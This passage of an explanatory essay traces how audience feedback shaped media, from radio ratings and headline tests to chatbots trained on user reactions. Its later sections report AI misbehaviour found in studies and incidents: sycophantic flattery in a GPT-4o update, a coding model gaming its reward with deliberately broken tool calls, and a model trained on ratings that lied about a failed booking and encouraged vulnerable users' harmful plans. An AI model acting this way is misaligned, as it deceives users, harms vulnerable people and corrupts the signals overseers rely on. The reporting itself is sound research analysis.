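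Hopkins was promoting his own methods, and a key did not ensure that two ads reached similar readers. Split runs, in which a newspaper printed two versions of an ad in alternate copies, later came close to a modern A/B test. National magazines and cheap parcel delivery also helped mail-order selling grow, so it is unclear how much of the style came from the keys.

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and Frank Stanton, a researcher at the broadcaster CBS, built the program analyzer to find out which parts of a radio programme people liked. Listeners pressed a green button when they liked what they heard and a red one when they did not. Pens recorded the presses on a moving strip of paper, so producers could see which minutes listeners disliked. CBS used the device for decades to test programmes and suggest revisions, but the network could not broadcast the old and new versions to comparable audiences,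 so nobody knows how much the revisions helped.

The A. C. Nielsen Company's first meters recorded which station a set was tuned to, but not who was in the room. Nielsen learned that from diaries in which people wrote down what they watched for a week. This information about viewers could affect which shows stayed on the air. In 1971 CBS cancelled *Hee Haw* and *Mayberry R.F.D.*, which were still among the 20 most popular shows, largely because their viewers were older and more rural than advertisers wanted. But a new federal rule also reduced the hours that networks could fill each evening, so CBS had to cancel some shows anyway.

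In most local markets, Nielsen collected viewing diaries during only four months of the year, called sweeps. Stations saved specials and sensational news reports for those months. This is better evidence that measurement affects programming than most of the history offers, because the same stations, with the same rivals and equipment, changed what they aired while Nielsen was collecting diaries. Measuring less often concentrated the pressure to raise ratings in those months.

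Daily national ratings shortened the delay in feedback without increasing its volume. In a sample of 1,200 homes, the rating of a show watched by 20% had a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way, so a network that reacted to a single night was often reacting to luck. Networks became quicker to cancel weak shows in the later 1970s, but by then ABC had also caught up with CBS and NBC, which gave all three more reason to hurry.

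People meters had a button for each member of the household, so networks could learn the age and sex of a show's viewers by the next day. Cable channels, video recorders and remote controls spread in the same years. Any of these changes could have caused the networks' growing interest in younger viewers and narrower audiences.

### Live numbers in the newsroom

A live dashboard shows editors how many people are reading each article, so they can rewrite a headline or move a story while it is still on the homepage. Editors could not do this with a printed newspaper.

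*All the News That's Fit to Click* (2021), by the sociologist Caitlin Petre, examines how journalists used audience metrics at Gawker Media and *The New York Times*, and how the analytics company Chartbeat designed its dashboard. Gawker displayed traffic rankings on office screens and tied some pay to traffic. Its writers found it hard to stop watching the numbers and felt pressure to post often, since each post was another chance of a hit. At the *Times*, most reporters had little access to the numbers, and editors often used them to support decisions they had already made.

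For *Metrics at Work* (2020), Angèle Christin compared a news site in New York with one in Paris, both of which used Chartbeat. In New York, editors followed the numbers closely while many staff writers ignored them. In Paris, writers and editors criticised the pursuit of clicks but kept checking their own figures and worrying about them.

The same kind of feedback, arriving equally fast, had different effects in different newsrooms, depending largely on who saw the numbers and whether they affected anyone's pay or status. Neither book can show what the sites would have published without dashboards, because print advertising was collapsing in the same years and publishers were coming to rely on Google and Facebook for readers.

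### What Upworthy's tests taught

Headline tests give more direct evidence of what a publisher can learn from fast feedback. Between January 2013 and April 2015, Upworthy assigned readers to versions of its articles 538 million times, according to Matias and colleagues. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and then chose the most promising few to test.

Robertson and colleagues analysed 12,448 tests in which Upworthy compared different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so a negative word added roughly one click for every 3,100 times the site showed the headline. Upworthy marketed itself as a source of positive news, so choosing headlines by clicks favoured wording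 that conflicted with its brand.

Among negative words, those linked with sadness increased clicks, while those linked with anger had no clear effect. Words linked with fear reduced clicks, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Upworthy randomly assigned whole headlines rather than single words, so headlines with more negative words may have differed in other ways that affected clicks.

Several teams have since checked or extended the result.

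- Matias (2024) asked researchers who had used the archive to repeat their work without the tests that the probable caching fault had affected. The results on negative words barely changed.
- Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced both findings from the original data. They then had language models judge the tone of each headline instead of counting words from a list. Negative headlines still drew more clicks, but positive ones no longer drew fewer.
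- Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, looked at whom the headlines were negative about. Negativity about groups that readers did not belong to raised engagement by 14.1%, and negativity about readers' own groups by only 1.6%.

In contrast, a much broader analysis, *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, found no average effect of negative wording across over 150,000 headline tests from 398 news platforms, but the effect varied greatly between platforms. Follow-up experiments suggested that these differences came from what readers wanted. People looking for credible news took negative language as a sign that someone was trying to manipulate them, and engaged less. People reading for enjoyment sometimes found it more appealing. The same feedback loop might therefore make headlines more negative on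 one site and less negative on another.

Rivals copied Upworthy's style, and in March 2015 Peter Koechley, one of Upworthy's founders, apologised for having "kind of" broken the internet. But Upworthy's own headlines drew fewer clicks over time. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the style had lost its novelty.

*The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) cites industry data on headlines that withhold a key fact to make people curious. Before Facebook changed its ranking in 2017 to show fewer of these headlines, people shared the top posts of this type millions of times. Afterwards, only two passed 200,000 shares. The decline is hard to interpret because publishers who gave up the style may have been responding to Facebook's change rather than to readers tiring of it.

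General lessons about wording also help much less than testing each headline. In *Anticipating Attention*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde (2021) studied more than a million headline tests that publishers ran with Chartbeat's software between 2015 and 2020. Among the 140,918 tests they kept for analysis, the median winner had a click rate 23% above the average for its test. In a test of two headlines, such a winner has a click rate about 60% higher than the loser's. The figure is probably too high for headline tests in general, because the researchers kept only tests with a statistically clear winner.

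Yet a model that had only the headlines and basic facts about each test, such as the site and the time, predicted the winners only modestly better than simple baselines. Hagar and colleagues concluded that any particular way of writing headlines makes only a marginal difference. Shulman and colleagues found a similarly slight benefit from simple wording. At *The Washington Post*, the correlation between how much two headlines differed in simplicity and how much they differed in clicks was only 0.055.

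A publisher that lost its feedback could therefore keep using a few rules, but it would lose most of the advantage of knowing which headline works for today's story. It could still use AI to write more candidates. Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* reports that AI-generated headlines did better on average than human ones in the first half of 2025. But Chartbeat sells headline testing, and newsrooms chose when to use AI.

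### How little most political messages persuade

Changing someone's vote is much harder than getting them to click, which takes almost no effort. In *The People's Choice* (1944), Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. About half kept the same preference from May to November, and only about 8% switched sides. Studies like this led to the limited-effects view that the media mostly reinforce what people already think. Joseph Klapper's *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) is the best-known statement of this view.

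Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, and found that in general elections between a Republican and a Democrat, contact from political campaigns almost always failed to persuade meaningful numbers of voters.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential election on about 34,000 people in 59 experiments. On average, an ad changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. The effects were similarly small regardless of the ad's message, who paid for it or who watched it.

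If every ad has nearly the same small effect, a campaign has little to gain from finding the best one. But small effects can still differ a lot in relative terms, and measuring those differences takes a great many tests.

### What campaigns gain by testing their ads

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 146 experiments that tested 617 video ads on about 500,000 people. Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had paid a company called Swayable to run these tests in 2018 and 2020. The dataset includes every test that met the researchers' criteria, so nobody could leave out disappointing results. Some of the researchers have a financial interest in Swayable.

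In each experiment, people watched either one of the campaign's ads or an unrelated public service video, such as one about smoking. They then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The table shows the results in percentage points, with a correction from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. "Down-ballot" means any race below the presidency.

| Races | Average effect of an ad | Standard deviation between ads | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
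|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 down-ballot | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.90 to 1.99 |
| 2020 down-ballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.00 to 0.85 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.14 to 0.50 |

The standard deviations measure how much the ads' true effects differed, after the researchers removed variation due to chance. On average they are about half the size of the mean effect, so an ad is commonly 50% better or worse than average. This fits the results of Coppock and his co-authors, since differences of 0.3 or 0.5 points are tiny in absolute terms. For the 2020 down-ballot races, the researchers could not rule out that all the ads were equally good.

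A campaign would probably have struggled to pick the better ads without testing them. Research assistants coded each ad for features that academics and consultants consider important, including its tone, its messenger, the emotions it appealed to and whether it cited facts. Almost none of these features had a consistent effect. The only partial exception was pushiness. In both sets of 2020 races, pushier ads tended to have larger effects on how favourably people saw the candidate, but not on how they planned to vote.

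Together, the main features explained 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice in 2018, 39% in the 2020 down-ballot races, and none in the 2020 presidential race. The lessons of 2018 would have been of little use to a campaign two years later. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that what persuades people depends on current events and on what the other side has just said.

They then simulated how much a typical US Senate campaign would gain from testing its ads. They assumed that, without testing, television ads win one extra vote for every $200 spent, that making an ad costs $15,000, and that each test participant costs $2.50.

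| Budget for ads and testing | Extra votes without testing | Further votes from testing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | 32% |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | 61% |

In the simulation, campaigns do best when they spend about 10% to 13% of their budget on testing. A richer campaign gains more from testing because it can afford to make and test more ads and it shows the winning ad to more people. With five times the money, it wins about six times as many votes, so testing increases the advantage of having more money.

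The effects are all small in absolute terms. To match the $200 figure, the researchers had to assume that an ad has about a hundredth of its survey effect in real life. An ad that shifts votes by 1.5 points in a survey would then shift them by 0.015 points in the field, or about 150 votes per million viewings. If testing finds an ad that is 50% better, the campaign would gain 225 votes instead. In a state with 5 million voters, the 15,197 votes in the table are 0.3% of the total, which could decide a very close race but not most others.

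Real campaigns probably gain less than the simulated ones. With 12% of a $5 million budget, a campaign could make 20 ads and show each to 6,000 people. In the archive, the average ad had about 350 to 720 viewers, too few to rank similar ads reliably. Some of the gains will also cancel out if both sides test their ads.

The simulation assumes that an ad that does 50% better in a survey also does 50% better on television. Testing this would require field experiments on many different ads, and Hewitt and colleagues know of no such test. People in the surveys answered right after watching, and stronger immediate effects might fade faster than weaker ones. Still, when the researchers reanalysed studies that had tested policy ads twice, six months apart, the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again.

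These tests also give campaigns less direct feedback than headline writers get. Headline tests can count clicks, which are what a news site is trying to increase. A campaign learns how people voted only once, when it can no longer change anything, and because ballots are secret, it can't tell which ad persuaded whom. Survey answers are a quick substitute for that information. Campaigns have come to rely on them more, and Swayable's share of the closest House races rose from 20% in 2018 to 56% in 2022.

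### Effects that build up over years

From the late 1960s, the communication researcher George Gerbner argued that studies of single messages missed television's main influence. According to his cultivation theory, people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the real world as more like the one on screen. Television showed far more violence than most viewers ever encountered, so he expected heavy viewers to overestimate the danger of crime and trust other people less.

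Surveys have generally found such a link, but it is weak, with a correlation of about 0.1. Critics point out that heavy viewers differ from light viewers in other ways. For example, people in dangerous neighbourhoods may stay at home and watch more television because they are afraid. The link often shrinks when researchers account for such differences, and they cannot randomly assign people to watch heavily for a decade.

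If cultivation does occur, ordinary A/B tests will miss it. Both groups in a headline test have usually read the same site for months or years, so the test detects only what one headline adds on one day. A site could make its headlines slightly gloomier after each of a thousand tests without ever measuring how the change affected its readers. Upworthy's editors compared versions only with one another and, according to Matias and colleagues, had no concept of a control group. To measure the cumulative effect, a publisher would have to give some readers untested headlines for years and then ask them about more than their clicks.

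## Training language models on users' reactions

Headline and ad tests help people choose among existing texts. Training a chatbot on its users' reactions changes the program that writes the text, so a pattern in past conversations can change the replies that everyone gets.

### From a reaction to a changed model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Training changes these probabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method, paid annotators compare replies, and the company trains the model to write more of the kind the annotators prefer. Users' reactions can supplement or replace the annotators' judgements, typically in five steps.

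1. The company records each reply together with what the user did next, such as giving a thumbs-up, adding an emoji, keeping an edit to some code or writing an annoyed message.
2. It turns the reaction into a number, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for anything else.
3. It trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict that number from the conversation and the reply.
4. The language model writes new replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from moving too far from where it started.
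5. The company tests the new version and releases it, and people start reacting to it.

Some systems skip the third step and train on the reactions directly.

The fourth step needs no users. A reward model can score millions of replies that nobody has read, so the company can search much harder for a high score than its users' reactions alone would allow. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses β for this optimization pressure. If r is a reply's reward, training with the usual penalty moves the model towards

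new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Suppose a flattering reply starts with a probability of 10% and a candid reply with 90%, and the flattering reply scores one point higher. Training with β = 1 raises the flattering reply's probability to 23%, and training with β = 3 raises it to 69%. Collecting more reactions would make the estimate of r more accurate, but the company chooses β and can raise it without collecting any more reactions.

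### Meta's hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process of training on users' reactions at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so learning whether a reply got a heart provides about 0.011 bits of information, a tenth as much as a reader's response to an Upworthy headline. Meta made up for this with volume. It trained its reward model on 1 million replies, 10% of which had a heart. At the usual rate, it takes about 100 million replies to collect those 100,000 hearts.

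The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. The reward model also seemed reliable. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a 0.95 correlation with the rate of hearts in live tests.

The researchers then trained three versions with fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, varying only the weight given to hearts. Each version answered at least 1 million prompts in a live A/B test.

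| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, and heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The two versions trained on heart reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end the conversation. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the model answers a greeting by wishing the person a wonderful day, as if they were leaving.

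This happened because people often add a heart as they say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. Nobody had assigned the goodbyes at random, so the reward model could not distinguish between goodbyes causing hearts and merely occurring alongside them. As with teasing headlines, more of the same data would not have solved this problem.

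The second and third versions learned from the same heart reactions, so the third behaved worse because of stronger optimization pressure. This is the clearest comparison of its kind from a live chatbot, and it suggests that a company could get much of the benefit of limiting feedback by giving the feedback less weight.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and doubts, and sometimes urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes they together weakened its main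 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear).

OpenAI tested the update on a small share of users, looking at their ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used ChatGPT. These users liked the update. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

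The *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many candidate versions of the model and compared a handful in A/B tests with users. The version called HH internally stood out because people preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI used people's reactions twice, first to train the candidates and then to choose among them. Because the A/B testing measured how much people liked each version, it was unlikely to reveal that the model was too eager to please.

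Users complained at once, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. If a rule had delayed all feedback, including complaints, by a month, the flattering version might have stayed in use much longer.

A slow update schedule did not prevent the failure, as OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It is less clear whether slower feedback would have helped. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But the daily return rate, which takes longer to measure than a thumbs-up, also favoured HH. A measure taken after several months might have exposed the problem, or it might have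 favoured HH too if people grew attached to the flattery.

Usage is also a doubtful measure of whether people are better off. In a month-long study that OpenAI ran with MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although unhappy people may have used it more.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the thumbs-up reward contributed to the sycophancy. The company has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the reward, and the late March version it restored was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT that year, but the cases involved more than one version and do not show how much the ratings contributed.

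### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, updates its models far more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next.

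In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best to stay silent unless p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted a 28% larger share of them. If the number of requests stayed the same, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) with far fewer interruptions. Here, very fast feedback taught a model to bother people less.

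The choice of reward can affect which suggestions a model learns to make. *The road to better completions* reports that GitHub originally designed its coding assistant, Copilot, to maximise acceptance rate. GitHub realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it also began to count how many characters people accepted and kept. Cursor's full reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion.

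*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Composer, a model for larger coding tasks. Each cycle turns billions of tokens from user interactions into rewards, changes the model, checks it on a set of coding tests and releases it. Cursor can do this as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and people sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

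Composer also learned two ways to raise its score without doing better work. It reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls in a fixed format. Cursor threw out examples with broken calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Its editing rate would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

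Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely in a live system but also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. That is probably true of code, which either works or doesn't. Users' complaints give less protection against flattery, because many of the people being flattered like it.

### Does fresh feedback prevent over-optimization?

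Cursor says it updates quickly so that its data stay on-policy, meaning that people are reacting to the version it is now training. Tab's training method estimates which changes to the model would raise the reward, and the estimate is valid only for the version that made the suggestions. Jackson and colleagues also argue that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

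Suppose a coding model asks a clarifying question on 5% of tasks, and people would be happiest if it did so on 10%. Reactions to this version show that extra questions help. If the company trains on those reactions for a long time, the model may end up asking questions on 30% of tasks, because none of the data comes from a version that asked too many. If the company instead collects new reactions every five hours, people's annoyance starts to show in the data soon after the rate passes 10%, and the next update can lower the rate.

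Frequent updates can correct a model that has taken a behaviour further than its reward justifies, but they cannot correct the reward itself, so they only help if the reward falls when the behaviour becomes excessive. The reward did not fall for Composer's questions. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward meant asking questions was always rewarded, so fresh data would have kept encouraging them. Both of Composer's tricks appeared in a training loop that used nearly on-policy data.

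Meta's experience with a slower feedback loop supports the first half of Cursor's argument. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025 and compared each with its predecessor in a week-long A/B test. Seven increased how often people chatted, by up to 8.8%, and how much they chatted, by up to 19.4%.

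The exception was version 12, which left the first measure almost unchanged and reduced the second by 2.9%. In 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from users, the reward model had scored version 12's replies above the previous version's, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a figure above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

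That threshold limits how much a model can change between rounds of human reactions. A company can stay below it by releasing small updates often, as Cursor does, or by making each monthly update less aggressive. The second option doesn't require fast feedback, and it worked well for the next versions of Meta's characters.

In step four, the language model constantly writes new replies, but no user sees them and an old reward model scores them. Researchers often call this on-policy training, even though it includes no new user reactions. Meta's goodbyes came out of a process like this. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, also used a fixed scoring model to train one version of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. Its replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much, and simulated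 users disengaged more often, even though the score penalised disengagement.

Cursor has not published a comparison of fast and slow updates based on the same number of reactions. Which speed works better may depend on the product, since in the simulations of repeated retraining, slower releases did better when the model strongly affected people.

### Learning from what people write back

A thumbs-down shows that something was wrong with a reply, while a message such as "I asked for a table" also shows what to change. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, people tried again and gave feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share was 83%. Only 1.25% of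 all messages contained praise. Written feedback of this kind is much more common than hearts, which users give to one reply in a thousand.

Jin and colleagues asked the model to rewrite unsatisfactory replies using people's comments, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. They also summarised each person's preferences from past conversations so the model could learn to suit different people.

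*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step method that uses no rewrites or reward models. It relies on the fact that a language model can usually identify what it did wrong after reading the user's next message.

1. The model answers a prompt, and the user writes back.
2. The same model reads the prompt again together with the user's later message, and recalculates how probable each token of its original answer would have been.
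3. Training makes tokens more likely if their probability went up and less likely if it went down.

If x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message and yᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, the training signal for that token is

Aᵢ = log P(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

For example, someone asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model says yes and adds a short explanation, and the person objects. If the first word of the explanation had a probability of 60% before the objection and 6% after it, its signal is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3. The signal for "yes" stays near zero or above. One complaint therefore produces a separate signal for each token, whereas a thumbs-down is a single rating of the whole answer.

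The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. One, Qwen3-8B, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of how often a judge prefers its answers to a reference model's, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. Qwen3-4B improved by 8.2 points on the first test but lost 1.2 points on difficult maths and coding prompts. The conversations were with older OpenAI models, so none of the data was on-policy. Detailed feedback can evidently be useful in small volumes and long after people gave it, which makes it hard to restrain by capping its volume or delaying its use.

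These tests measured how well models follow instructions, not how they influence people. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises whatever the user privately wants from a reply, such as a shorter answer or a compliment. A model can also adapt to a user's messages within the conversation, without any training.

The experiments with Ash show how early signals can make flattery attractive to a company that cares about a later signal. Zhu and colleagues trained a model to predict 39 outcomes after each reply, ranging from the person's next message to whether they would return days later. In simulated conversations, they had Ash write four possible replies at each turn and use the one with the highest predicted value. A separate model then estimated how likely the person was to return.

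| What the system selected for | Change in predicted return, in percentage points | Change in words per user message |
|---|---|---|
| The person coming back | +0.78 | +0.4 |
| The person agreeing with Ash | +1.47 | −2.4 |
| A mix of 26 signals | +1.54 | −0.3 |

Selecting directly for return visits worked poorly, because a single reply barely changes the chance that someone comes back next week. Selecting for agreement worked almost as well as the best-balanced mix. It also reduced signs of distress, but Zhu and colleagues think people were disclosing less rather than feeling better.

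Slingshot AI then trained a version of Ash on the mix of signals and tested it for three weeks on about 6,700 users per group. The share of people who returned after a day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned after a week rose by 2.60. Agreement and appreciation rose, but so did signs of insight and of people taking helpful action. The result is encouraging, although return rates don't measure whether people recovered.

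### Targeting a few people or flattering everyone

Before the GPT-4o incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how bad the effects of training on ratings could get (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used simulated users, an imperfect substitute, because exposing real people to some of the replies would have been unethical.

The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as those users might. Training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the updated model went through the next round. The conversations covered four kinds of situation.

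- People told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. The model learned to encourage them.
- People asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to claim that it had succeeded.
- People asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- People asked political questions that revealed their views. The model learned to agree, however extreme the views were.

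The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, the researchers assumed that all users would reward it, which is unrealistic for therapy in particular. They therefore changed the mix of therapy users so that most rewarded good advice and only a minority were easy to exploit. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

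An example shows why the model needed that information. Suppose encouraging a harmful plan gains one point from an exploitable user and loses one point from anyone else. If 2% of users are exploitable, a model that encourages everyone loses an average of 0.96 points per user, while a model that encourages only the exploitable users gains an average of 0.02. Targeting raises the score only if the model can tell the two groups apart, so these experiments suggest that detail matters more than volume or speed.

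The researchers tried mixing in ordinary safety training data, which improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead tried to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity detected little of the problem, and none of it when only 2% of users were exploitable.

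The results show what training can produce when ratings reward harm, but they don't measure how often real people give such ratings. The GPT-4o incident showed that real ratings can favour flattery, though not that ChatGPT had learned to single out vulnerable people.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* that hiding personal details, a possible safeguard, changes who gets the flattery. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on conversations with simulated users, varying only the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from 0% to 50%. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Other Reddit users had already judged half of the posters to be in the wrong.

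Before training, the model took the side of 34% of the posters who were at fault. When it could not see what the simulated users wanted, training raised this figure by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of users who wanted validation, and left it unchanged when no users wanted validation. After training, the model could still tell who was at fault about as well as before, but it took everyone's side more readily. Asking it to be honest barely helped, since the rise was 11 points for posters at fault who asked to hear if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request.

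The model rarely tried challenging users during training, so it had few chances to learn that some would have preferred this to flattery. It therefore flattered them even though the calculation above would predict no flattery in this case, since users who wanted candour should have lowered flattery's score.

When the model could see the simulated users' goals, it behaved much as it had in the study by Williams and colleagues. It sided with people who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was harder on the others than before. With less detail about users, it mildly flattered all of them instead of treating some of them in extreme ways. Which is worse depends on how vulnerable the people given extreme treatment are and how many others there are.

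The experiment also needed only 12,800 conversations (100 training steps of 128 each), which a popular chatbot would have in minutes. But each simulated user returned a score for emotion after the conversation, so the model got far more feedback from each user than it would from an occasional heart reaction.

### What the companies' cases can separate

The live systems differ in almost every property of their feedback.

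| System | Volume | Frequency of updates | Latency | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | Five major updates in about a year | Same conversation for ratings, a day for return visits | Thumbs up or down |
| Meta AI (hearts) | 1 million labelled replies | One experiment | Usually the same conversation | A heart or none |
| Meta's characters | Millions of interactions | Eight releases in nine months | Up to 10 minutes to see if a person continues | Mainly annotators' comparisons |
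| Cursor Tab | 400 million requests a day | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Seconds | Accepted or rejected |
| Cursor Composer | Billions of tokens per update | Up to every five hours | Within an hour | Edits kept and follow-up messages |

High frequency is clearly not necessary for harm, since OpenAI and Meta ran into trouble with slow schedules. The table cannot show whether it adds to the harm, because Cursor's loops, which are the fastest, also have enormous volume and a different kind of user. Cursor's users are programmers who soon find out whether the code works, while someone who gets bad advice about a marriage may never find out that it was bad. Companies also choose which failures to publish, so counting the published ones would be misleading.

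A small experiment in Japan came closer to changing one thing at a time. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, put a talking robot in a public place for 12 days, where it had over 1,400 encounters. A bandit algorithm chose among six combinations of speaking speed and length. The researchers compared three rewards: a good rating, a properly closed conversation and a conversation of at least two turns. Each reward led the robot to favour different ways of speaking. A company could run the same kind of comparison on a chatbot, changing only how soon or how often the model learns from reactions. To find out whether the faster version had become more manipulative, the company would need a measure the model was not trained on, such as how often the model tells people they are wrong.

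## Learning from replies within one conversation

A chatbot can adjust to a person within seconds, without further training. Suppose a campaign group tells a chatbot to argue for a higher fuel tax, and it starts with air pollution. If a man replies that he drives 40 miles to work and could not afford the tax, the chatbot's next message can describe rebates for rural drivers.

This works because a language model writes each reply from the whole conversation so far. When Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue with people, their software sent it the full transcript every time it needed a new message. In symbols, the model draws its reply from

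P(reply | instructions, conversation so far; weights)

A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while people chat with it. The model adjusts to a user only through the growing text of their conversation, so the adjustment is lost when the user starts a new one.

Stored memory makes the adjustment last beyond one conversation. Many chatbots save notes about a person, such as "drives 40 miles to work", and add them to later conversations. The notes do not change the weights and affect only the replies that person gets, whereas retraining changes the weights for everyone.

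Feedback within a conversation is very low in volume because it comes from one person, but it arrives in seconds and the model responds to it at every turn. It is also very detailed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English text carries about one bit per letter, so a 20-word message carries about 100 bits, as much as the responses of 900 Upworthy readers. Most of that information has no bearing on how to persuade the sender, but a few words can reveal which argument failed.

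### Conversations compared with fixed messages

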